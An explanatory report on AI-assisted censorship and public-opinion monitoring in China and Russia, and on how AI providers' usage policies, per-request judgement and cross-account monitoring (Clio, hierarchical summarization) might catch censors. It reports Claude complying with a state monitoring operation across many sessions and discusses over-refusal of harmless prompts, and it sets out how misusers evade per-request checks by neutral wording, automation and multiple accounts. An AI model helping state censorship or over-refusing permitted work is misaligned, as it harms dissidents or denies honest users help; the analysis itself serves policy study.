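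It did so with very little AI, so a state can run the whole workflow without a language model. Staff searched mainly by hand. Hoaxlines' *Documents from the recent #RussianCensorFiles* (2023) notes that the center also used Brand Analytics, a commercial product for monitoring media and social networks. To improve on these methods, the regulator commissioned a leading technical university to develop an automated system called Vepr.

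Besides doing the monitoring that led to deletions, the center compiled reports for the Ministry of Justice on people and groups the ministry might declare "foreign agents", according to Belovodiev's *Monitoring of the Monitors*. An earlier leak, which the New York Times reported in 2022, showed that Roskomnadzor labelled news outlets as pro-government, anti-government or apolitical and gave security agencies details about critics. Some of those critics later fled or were arrested, according to CFR's *Russia’s Internet Censor Also Surveillance Machine*.

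### Six tasks and who uses them

The work in these offices breaks down into six tasks.

| Task | What it produces | Who uses it next |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | A notice that a post or topic is spreading | The official who decides whether to look closer |
| Summaries | A short account of what people are saying | The official who judges the risk and may ask for a directive |
| Topic detection | Groups of posts, with counts and links | The analyst who identifies the event; later, whoever lists posts for removal |
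| Explanations of coded language and banned history | The meaning of a nickname, image or date | Analysts, and platform staff who write keyword lists and instructions |
| Translation | Posts in a language the office can read | Everyone from the analyst onwards |
| Labelled examples | Texts marked by subject or risk | Engineers who train or test a classifier |

Alerts are the first step and require the least intelligence. In 2018 one unnamed government unit asked for five kinds of alert, triggered by heavy resharing, listed keywords, posts from influential people, activity on websites with a history of trouble, and anniversaries such as that of the Tiananmen massacre. The propaganda department of Liucheng county, in Guangxi, wanted a warning within 15 minutes whenever its system found something on its lists. A district in Beijing required early warnings to be at least 80% accurate, so it apparently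 accepted that up to one in five might be wrong. A language model adds little to a count of reposts, but it could filter out some false alarms.

ChinaFile found a real summary similar to the invented note about the almond weather. Within hours of the news of Li Wenliang's death, a company called Warming High-Tech drafted a special report for "relevant central authorities". In it, the company described the grief and anger online and said officials would have to respond urgently. Some of its advice could have come from a health department, such as sending more support to the affected regions and answering people's demands quickly. The company also urged officials to find rumours and ill-intentioned material from "foreign forces" and "shut them down". Nobody outside the government knows whether the recipients followed any of this advice.

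Companies already sell software for writing such reports. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a product from the firm Eefung that is supposed to make analysts more than ten times as efficient, though that figure appears to be the company's own.

Topic detection makes deletion easier. When software groups the 412 posts about the smell, it also produces a list of them, so an official who decides to delete them doesn't have to search for them again. Older tools matched shared words, so they could easily have put a joke about almond weather and a complaint about headaches into different groups. A language model can recognize that both are about the leak.

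A recent case illustrates the explanation of coded language. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. As Law recounts, discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user joked to a colleague about "immortality", and the message never arrived. This ordinary word had presumably been harmless the week before, but somebody, or some system, had since connected it with the two presidents. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports that the live-streaming platform YY began to censor words connected with the coronavirus on 31 December 2019, one day after doctors tried to warn the public.

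Context can matter as much as vocabulary. A censorship worker quoted by Batke and Edelson explained that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang", the region where China has interned Uyghurs. Censors can also struggle to recognize references to forbidden history, because the authorities cannot publish a list of banned events without reminding people of them. A young employee who has never read an honest account of Tiananmen in 1989 may miss a joke about it, but an AI system trained on uncensored text can explain the joke.

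Translation matters most for China's minority languages. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because too few people speak them to interest most companies. China has only about 1.7 million ethnic Koreans, for instance. Millions of people therefore post in languages that the main automated systems cannot filter, and platforms still advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

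The state is paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, that develops language models for all four languages. The laboratory openly aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that finds topics, tracks trends and issues early warnings. It wants to cover minority regions at home and countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. ASPI's evidence consists mostly of websites, research grants and procurement notices. It shows what the state wants to build and that some testing has begun, but not that a censor has deleted a Tibetan post because a model translated it.

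### The dataset on a Baidu server

The most concrete evidence of language models in this work is a set of labelled examples. In March 2025, China Media Project described hundreds of gigabytes of data that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the data contained 133,000 items. Most were articles from 2024, ranging from official announcements to sensational opinion pieces, and every item came with the same instruction to a language model.

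The instruction told the model to work as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and to place the article in one of 38 categories. Some, such as sports and culture, were harmless. The three with the highest priority were military affairs, "social developments" and "current affairs developments". The chemical leak would have belonged under "social developments", which covered social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods and emergencies. When China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot the instruction and an article, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read.

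The stated goal was to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". The instruction did not mention deletion. Apart from the priorities, the task resembled sorting articles by subject in a news archive.

Nobody has established who owned the data. China Media Project could not confirm that it belonged to Baidu, and a company's server may hold a customer's files. It is also unclear whether a regulator or a company chose the categories, and what happened to an article after the model labelled it. China Media Project found that some of the articles had since disappeared from the internet, including one that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg". This suggests that the labels led to deletion but does not show it, since a platform or an author could have removed the articles for other reasons. The dataset is good evidence that somebody used a language model, or planned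 to, to sort news for opinion monitors, but most accounts that describe it as a censorship system go further than this evidence.

### First scans and human judgement

Platforms still divide the work much as Weibo did in 2011, with software scanning first and people settling the unclear cases. In the systems Ryan and colleagues describe, the software also scans images, audio and video and sorts the unclear cases by risk, while reviewers handle satire and coded speech. Baidu claims its system records each decision and uses it to train the model, so a reviewer who removes a post about the almond weather also labels an example for training.

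Baidu and Tencent sell these tools to other companies. Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, and a small forum that cannot afford its own censors can buy the tools as a cloud service. Baidu also offers a version that customers run on their own servers. ASPI argues that the law has in effect created a market in which large technology companies compete to make censorship cheaper.

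The companies still hire people. ASPI examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen" and a strong sense of the news, and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low pay for office work in a Chinese city. Many also expected reviewers to report the software's mistakes and any new slang. ASPI concludes that AI now does much of the censorship but still depends on human judgement, and expects that dependence to shrink. ASPI's evidence on how the tools perform comes largely from the companies that sell them.

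Reviewers have little time to use their judgement. An employee of a large search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that frontline staff inspect more than 10,000 items a day. That leaves less than three seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. At that speed a reviewer can recognize "almond weather" as a forbidden topic but cannot investigate what it means, so somebody else has to work out the meaning beforehand and put it in the instructions.

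Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested an automated system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They argue that its main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. On this evidence, the software is better at monitoring than at deciding what to delete.

### The authoritarian data problem

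One explanation for such gaps is that censorship damages the data censors need. Yang and Roberts named this problem in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). People who fear punishment keep quiet or use code, and platforms delete much of what they do say. The more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent remain to train its classifiers, and the worse those classifiers become. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that the data reflect what Chinese citizens will say in public, which may be very different from what they believe. In a crisis, people start to say what they had been holding back, and the classifier's training data contain nothing like it.

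Censorship changes what a model learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which is censored, and Chinese Wikipedia, which is not. Word embeddings represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings associated very different adjectives with "democracy", "freedom" and "collective action".

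In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested whether this makes AI worse at censorship, using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. He found that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. More data did not easily solve the problem, though data from freer countries helped. Law considers such data only partly useful, because people on Western platforms don't write in the codes that people use on Weibo.

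*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), however, warned that a language model can learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples, because it has already learned a great deal about language from other text. If so, a shortage of examples matters less than it did for older classifiers. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that classifiers based on language models could effectively reproduce real moderation decisions in five countries. But reproducing past decisions is easier than recognizing a new kind of protest, which is where Yang expects failures. Evasion has also become harder. According to Batke and Edelson, posts that disguised sensitive words with homophones in 2015 stayed up three times as long as similar posts without them. By 2021, both Baidu and Tencent were checking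 for homophones.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that the rarity of real threats is a further difficulty that better models cannot remove. In its example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are dangerous to the regime. The system will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

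A classifier's alarms are more likely to be right once somebody has isolated a topic. In the invented town, 11 of the 412 posts about the smell propose a gathering. A classifier with the same accuracy would find about 11 of them and wrongly flag about four others, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can filter predictable content and help human reviewers decide what to read first. Their argument applies much less to a classifier that sorts posts about last night's leak than to one that searches a whole population for dissidents.

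The data problem also affects classifiers more than summaries. A model that summarizes 412 posts doesn't need to have seen "almond weather" before, because the posts themselves supply most of the context. If automatic filters are bad at recognizing new forms of dissent, officials have more reason to want a quick summary of what people have started to say.

Where a model was made may affect how much it helps a censor. Roberts said in an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that DeepSeek had refused some of her questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A censor who asked a censored model about a banned event might have the same trouble. Yang's finding about data from freer countries suggests that a foreign model trained on uncensored text could fill some of those gaps, though he did not test censors' use of foreign AI assistants.

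### From a monitoring report to a deleted post

Procurement notices seldom mention deletion. According to ChinaFile, in most of them the buyer asks for help to "handle" public opinion, and the Chinese word, *chuzhi*, can mean answering a complaint, burying it under friendly comments or removing it. A few are more explicit. The Sichuan branch of a national network security body wanted to block or delete information with "one click". Liucheng's propaganda department wanted staff to be able to "submit blocking tasks" from its monitoring system.

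The clearest link between monitoring and deletion comes from a 2017 notice to bidders from the State Taxation Administration, which had no power to delete posts itself. If a story caused serious negative opinion, the contractor would have to collect the sources and links so that the tax authority could ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body in charge of the internet, to "assist with post deletion". The notice describes a plan, however, and predates the current generation of language models.

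The documents establish that government offices buy monitoring, that some want it partly to delete posts, and that in Hangzhou and Moscow the same offices handled both monitoring and deletion. They also show that companies have added language models to monitoring products and that platforms use AI for the first scan. That summaries written by language models lead to deletions is an inference, because none of these sources traces such a summary to an official's decision and then to a deleted post. Nor do they measure how often this happens or how many of the posts would have come down anyway. OpenAI has tied some ChatGPT accounts to Chinese agencies, but those users' requests don't show what officials did with the answers.

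Such a record would be hard to obtain. Some contractors have to sign confidentiality agreements. When several opinion reports from Hangzhou appeared online in May 2020, the regulator ordered its offices to purge their internal reports.

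## The case for judging each request by what it asks

An AI provider faces the same problem as anyone looking for that record. When an analyst pastes in the 412 posts about the smell, the provider sees the posts and the request, but it usually doesn't learn who will read the answer or what that reader will decide. A provider with a request-level policy accepts this limit and judges only what the request or conversation shows.

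The first argument for this view is that the work is ordinary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied, rather than to write something new. After the leak in the invented town, reporters and the health office need the same groupings and translations as the contractor, and a rights group abroad needs to know what "almond weather" means before the posts disappear.

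People who study censorship need the same help as censors, since their methods can be very similar. If an AI system declined to group Chinese posts about a riot, neither King and colleagues nor a county internet office could use it for that task.

If a provider instead refused every request that looked like something a censor might send, it would also refuse honest users, because the clues are mostly subject, language and place names, which honest requests share. Models have a poor record with clues of this kind. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is long out of date, but false alarms persist. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* warns that a user whose request is automatically blocked has not necessarily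 broken any rule.

Suspicion can also fall more heavily on some users than others. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the same requests from simulated users with different biographies. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. The study tested only one old model, which had not been told to look for censors. A model told to look for Chinese censors might well do worse, since an exiled journalist who writes in Chinese would look more suspicious than a monitoring contractor who writes in English.

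Providers have sometimes made their rules too broad and then narrowed them. In its *Usage Policy update* (2025), Anthropic loosened its restrictions on political content to allow legitimate debate and research. OpenAI gives a more general reason for caution in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

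That argument works better against a model that improvises than against a published rule. A company that bans censorship in its terms of service also makes a moral judgement, but customers can read the ban in advance and dispute it.

### What the providers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention censorship, though several bans come close to covering it. Customers may not interfere with other people's exercise of their human rights, or monitor and profile individuals' private or sensitive information without authorization. They also may not use the services for "demobilization activities", a term listed beside election interference but not defined. They need OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose.

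An official who deletes a call for a Saturday gathering is presumably interfering with someone's human rights. The analyst who summarized the posts is harder to classify, because a public complaint about a headache may not be private information and a county internet office may not count as law enforcement.

The usage policies govern customers. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI keeps firm limits only where it thinks people need protection.

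The firmest commitments are the "red-line principles". In the version published a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) promised that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found these principles unchanged. They plainly cover a system for hunting dissidents, but they don't define "mass surveillance", so it is unclear whether they cover a one-paragraph summary of complaints about a smell.

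Mowshowitz also noticed that, in the rules no user can override, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on stopping models from exposing private information or breaking applicable law. The emphasis on law does little to prevent censorship in China, where a platform employee who deletes the nurse's video is obeying the law.

Anthropic has the most specific ban. Its customers may not "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization", even where local law allows it. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the same words from an earlier version, at a time when the FBI and other American agencies were unhappy with the company's restrictions on surveillance. Anthropic also forbids customers to track people's online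 activities, communications or associations without consent, or to improve tools built for that purpose.

The exemptions matter as much as the ban. Anthropic permits aggregated or anonymized analysis, content moderation and journalism, provided that nobody uses them for a forbidden purpose. At seven in the morning, the summary of the almond weather is aggregated analysis because it names no resident and picks out only one post, the nurse's video. If the county official uses it at nine to choose which posts to remove, it has served a forbidden purpose. The analyst may not have known that this would happen, and the model that wrote the summary could not have predicted it.

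The exemption for moderation has a similar problem. An employee who removes the posts because the platform prohibits rumours is moderating, but under Batke and Edelson's definition, the same employee is censoring if provincial officials asked for the removal. The request to the AI system could be identical in both cases.

Anthropic describes its policy as rules about how people use its products. The policy excludes no industry outright, so a public opinion monitoring company is not barred because of its business. The user's identity still matters in some cases. Anthropic bars users in regions it does not serve, whatever they ask for. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, it offers some governments looser terms for uses such as foreign intelligence analysis, after considering their legal powers and democratic oversight, but the ban on censorship still applies to them.

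Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent but does not mention censorship or the suppression of dissent. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Several Chinese monitoring suppliers have built DeepSeek's R1 model into their products. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice, so using it for censorship does not breach the licence.

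| Rules | Censorship and dissent | Surveillance | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | Not named; interference with human rights banned | Monitoring of individuals' private information banned | Purpose; identity for security and police customers |
| OpenAI, Model Spec red lines | Persecution and eroding civic participation | Mass surveillance | What the output would help to do |
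| Anthropic, usage policy | Censorship for governments banned by name | Tracking of online activity banned | Purpose and beneficiary; identity for exceptions |
| Anthropic, constitution | Political freedom is a value to weigh | Freedom from undue surveillance is a value to weigh | Content, context and likely senders |
| Google, prohibited use policy | Not named | Tracking without consent banned | Content and purpose |
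| DeepSeek R1, MIT License | Not named | Not named | Nothing |

Most of these rules depend on a purpose, which is often missing from the request. A model that has to answer within seconds needs some way to handle requests without one.

### Imagining everyone who might send the message

The most developed method comes from Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

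Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and to choose the way of responding that would be best overall if all of them received it. So many people use Claude that this is close to what actually happens, and each answer works like a policy for everyone who sends that message.

Besides the share of senders who mean harm, Claude has to consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what anyone can already find. It has to weigh these against what honest senders would lose if it refused. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small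 or the benefits to everyone else are large.

The analyst's first request is for a one-paragraph summary of the posts. Reporters, doctors, the plant's insurer, an environmental group, a student, a worried relative with a long chat history, or a monitoring contractor could all plausibly send it. The summary would save most of them an hour of reading, and it may show a doctor that the smell is making people sick. The contractor's client might use it to silence the town, which is a serious harm, but might also use it to evacuate the streets near the plant. A refusal would deny the summary to all the honest senders to slow one reader who could, with some effort, read the posts.

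So the best response for the group is to write the summary, though the method can still shape what goes into it. Hardly anyone in the group needs the usernames of the eleven people who proposed a gathering, so Claude could report that eleven posts suggest meeting on Saturday and leave out the names. A reporter would lose little, since she still has the posts.

The request to explain "almond weather" is shorter and a little more delicate. A relative, a translator or an out-of-town doctor would ask it in the same words, and a platform employee could use the same one-sentence answer to choose a phrase for a keyword list. Claude should still explain the phrase, because the whole town is already using the joke and an outsider who doesn't understand it may miss a public health emergency.

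Small differences in wording affect who is likely to send a request. Suppose the message asks for every nickname, misspelling and homophone that residents use for the leak, one per line, ready for a search tool. Researchers and health officials would still send it, since they also have to find posts, but a relative wouldn't, so censors make up a larger share of the senders. A request to rank the eleven organizers by influence and find their real names changes the group much more. Some reporters would want that list to arrange interviews. But Gallagher and Miller found that Weibo's managers were most likely to order a report to the authorities when a user was influential, and the harm to a person who gets a visit from the police is hard to undo. Claude should refuse to identify the organizers, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids it when the aim is to surveil or harm them.

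The method works best when the sender states the purpose. Almost nobody would have an honest reason to write "Mark the posts we should ask the platform to delete before Saturday's gathering, for the county propaganda department." A novelist or a trainer of moderators might write something similar, but not usually with 412 real posts attached. Claude can refuse this request without guessing anyone's nationality. If the analyst then leaves out the purpose and asks for a plain summary, Claude can still take the earlier message into account, unless the analyst starts a new chat.

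Many requests fall between these cases. One example is the instruction in the Baidu dataset that includes the phrase "data annotator for public sentiment management". A reader who knows the Chinese industry would recognize the phrase, but many buyers of public sentiment monitoring mainly want to know what people think of them. Two careful people could reach opposite answers about this instruction by assuming different groups of senders, and so could two versions of the same model.

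### What tests of models have measured

A request-level policy also depends on models behaving as their developers intend, which they do imperfectly. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin notes. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of how the models should behave, using prompts generated for each statement and language models to judge whether the responses complied. It found gaps of up to 20% between what developers had published and what the models did. In one failure, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about realistic optimism by making guarantees it could not keep. None of this evidence is specific to censorship, but a model that breaks an explicit rule about tone may also break a vaguer one about political repression.

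*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject. It has 585 prompts in seven categories of political and social harm, set in 34 countries, and was written because earlier safety tests had rarely covered areas such as propaganda, surveillance and the control of information. Open-weight models did badly. Mistral-7B, a small French model, gave harmful help in 97–98% of cases in some categories, including historical revisionism, propaganda and political manipulation. Those figures describe a weak model from 2023 in its worst areas, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would respond to a censor's request.

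A larger problem is that the researchers wrote requests whose harm a careful reader can recognize, because they wanted to know whether models would refuse them. A good score means that a model refuses people who say what they are doing. The test doesn't cover requests like the one to explain "almond weather", which looks harmless and usually is, so that refusing it would normally be a mistake.

Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Model Spec. He writes that many of its new examples have such obvious answers that they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

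A more useful test would send the model the same 412 posts in different contexts, and in Chinese, Korean and English. The user would be a reporter in one version, a health official in another, and an employee of the county internet office who mentions the job in passing in a third. A fourth version would give no context. The researchers would count both the honest users the model refuses and the censors it helps, because counting only the censors would favor a model that refused everybody.

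### The sender who looks like everyone else

Even a model that passed such a test perfectly would help the careful censor. A model that imagines all the plausible senders of a request gives them all the same response, so a contractor who words a request as a reporter would gets the same help as the reporter. Anthropic openly accepts this drawback where the possible harm is moderate, and it notes that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. OpenAI places requests that could be innocent or abusive, depending on context, in a gray zone.

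An argument in Anthropic's constitution makes this drawback look more serious. Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and clerks, any of whom could refuse. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and to refuse as well. Liu Lipeng, the disobedient Weibo censor, could refuse because he knew where he worked. A model that receives 412 posts and a polite request has much less information about who it is working for, so it can follow this advice only when someone reveals that the work is for censorship.

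More context would help a model judge requests. According to Constantin, the new Spec has guidance on using past chats and memories. If a user described a job at the internet office last week, a model with access to that chat can interpret today's request differently. This stretches the idea of judging a request by its own content only slightly, since the information still comes from what one user has chosen to tell the model.

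It also does little about software that sends requests automatically. OpenAI explains that when a developer builds a model into another product, the model cannot detect whether a separate person is using that product, or what that person does with the output. A monitoring contractor would probably use a program that sends each morning's posts to the model and pastes the reply into a template, so there may be no conversation history to draw on.

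Automation also distorts estimates of who is asking. Suppose that 999 reporters, doctors and residents each request one summary, while one contractor's program requests 999, one for each county it covers. Only one sender in a thousand works for censors, but that sender receives half of the summaries. A model that answers each message separately cannot count how many requests each sender makes.

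## The case for judging patterns across requests and accounts

The company that runs the model can count requests, and its records might show one account asking for all 999 summaries at seven every morning. AI companies employ investigators who use records like these to find misuse. Their case for reviewing patterns is that some misuse is visible only when someone looks at many harmless requests together.

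In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a gray zone, such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. The company said that, to catch abuse without disrupting everyone else, it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". A model can then keep translating for other users while investigators ban the few accounts that misuse the translations.

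OpenAI's clearest examples come from hacking. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so hackers mostly asked for ordinary pieces of code and probably used them elsewhere. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting such misuse, starts from the same premise that each piece looks unobjectionable and the pieces are worrying only together. The five requests about the almond weather fit this premise less well, because even the morning report they produce together could be innocent.

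### Summarizing one user's activity

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The usual safety filter cannot distinguish the two because it scores each interaction separately. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method Anthropic built for this problem.

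First, a language model summarizes each interaction, meaning a user's prompt and Claude's response. The original can be as long as a book, but the summary is at most a few hundred words. It records what the user seemed to want, any effects outside the conversation, and details such as the language. Because the summaries are short, a model can then read hundreds of them together and report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report describes the types of use and the harm they might do, assigns a level of harm, and cites typical interactions. An employee then reads the reports that look serious, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and decides whether the user has broken the rules.

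For the contractor who monitors the invented town, the second report might read:

> The user submits batches of social media posts from 31 counties, usually between 6:30 and 7:30 on weekday mornings. For each county, the user requests a summary, counts by topic and a two-minute report for an official. The user often asks what local nicknames mean. Most reports end with a risk grade.

None of the five requests would have revealed the other 30 counties. The report makes it very unlikely that the requests came from a worried relative or a local doctor, though a national disaster agency could still produce the same pattern.

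Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports, which matter most for monitoring, highly reliable in practice. They gave no comparable figure because these reports involve more abstract inferences and are harder to check.

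The model works from a written description of possible harms and an instruction to flag anything else overtly harmful. It once flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the description had not covered. The instruction probably helps less with a report on county complaints, because nothing in the report is overtly harmful. A reviewer would already have to know why such a report could matter.

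### Grouping conversations from many accounts

Hierarchical summarization usually looks at one user at a time. Anthropic had already built a tool, Clio, that looks across many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how it works:

1. A model reduces each conversation to a few features, such as its topic, its language and the number of turns.
2. Software converts the description of the topic into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then divides the conversations into clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster center, moving each center to the average of its members and repeating.
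3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, leaving out private information.
4. The system arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings, which an analyst can browse on a map and color by size, growth rate or safety score.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it finds misuse. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost only $48.81.

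In an early case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations, spread over many accounts, in which users asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff looked at the accounts, they found a coordinated scheme and removed the accounts. Software that looks for repeated wording would have missed some of the schemes Clio uncovered.

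If the contractor's employees used 20 accounts, Clio might put their requests in one cluster, titled something like "Summarize residents' complaints in Chinese counties". The cluster would probably also include conversations from reporters and researchers, because Clio groups conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what users intend. It also misses rare behavior, so requests from a single county office that sends five a day might never form their own cluster.

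Both methods have been in use for some time. Anthropic (2025) credited them, along with filters on individual messages, with helping it find and ban accounts in several investigations that March. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in the spring of 2026 three outside research groups used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. As Anthropic (2026) explains, a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the totals. The pilot showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. An investigator who asked "Is this user monitoring public opinion?" would get a much larger group than one who asked "Is this user helping a government suppress speech?", and many in the larger group would be marketing firms.

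People can also spread work over several accounts and models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive caught cyberattacks split up this way about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. The monitor adds up faint signs of suspicion, and requests to summarize complaints might show very few of them.

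### What human investigators add

Software can flag accounts for attention, but investigators also use evidence from outside the conversations. OpenAI described a group of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to handle one technical job. Many were active during the same narrow periods of the day, at hours consistent with time zones that include China and Korea. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

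Payment records and internet addresses can also connect accounts. When Anthropic described how Chinese AI companies had tried to copy Claude's abilities, it attributed one operation of more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and their traffic was synchronized. The operation used Claude partly to create "censorship-safe alternatives to policy sensitive queries", so investigators looking for copying have already found a censorship task by following a pattern across accounts.

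*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the published case closest to this report's subject, an operation in China that used Claude for what it called public opinion monitoring. Every day an automated process took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles, scored them by political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials. It changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The briefings listed dissidents, activists and ethnic minorities as threats to stability, and some recommended measures that only a state could carry out. Anthropic concluded with medium confidence that a contractor was doing this for government clients. The steady daily volume pointed to a bureaucracy, and shared infrastructure led investigators to a second group of accounts.

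This is good evidence that a monitoring business can leave a recognizable pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern was needed to detect it. The operator had told Claude to play an analyst serving the Chinese government, so a model judging requests one at a time could have detected the purpose from that instruction alone.

The same report describes a city cyber police unit that used Claude to track online sentiment, query a government database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Anthropic linked the unit to two other users in Chinese state security or policing. Anthropic admits that in one of the three cases Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention". Pattern-level review eventually caught what the model had missed, but by then Claude had done much of the work, and a ban can only prevent further reports.

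### The cost to privacy

To find these patterns, a provider has to process conversations that users may think of as private. Anthropic designed Clio to limit the intrusion. One model describes each conversation without identifying details, the software discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any finished summaries that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters that remained.

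That result applies to the version of Clio used for research. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts, which they must do to ban anyone. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that only a small number of authorized Anthropic employees can see these results. A search for censors would use this less private version, so users would have to rely on the company's control over its own staff.

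Even the research version may reveal more than its designers expected. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on a mix of real and artificial medical conversations. An outsider who knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom could extract the medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong. The share fell when the system processed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters. Imperial College London separately audited the 2026 pilot and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they have in mind.

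Searching conversations for users who help censors find material to delete would pose the greatest risk to people whom censors already threaten. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then used Clio to group them. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, and staff investigated the few clusters that looked suspicious. An equivalent search for censors would start with conversations about protests and accidents in China. Exiles, reporters and researchers write many of those, and a leak could endanger their relatives or sources.

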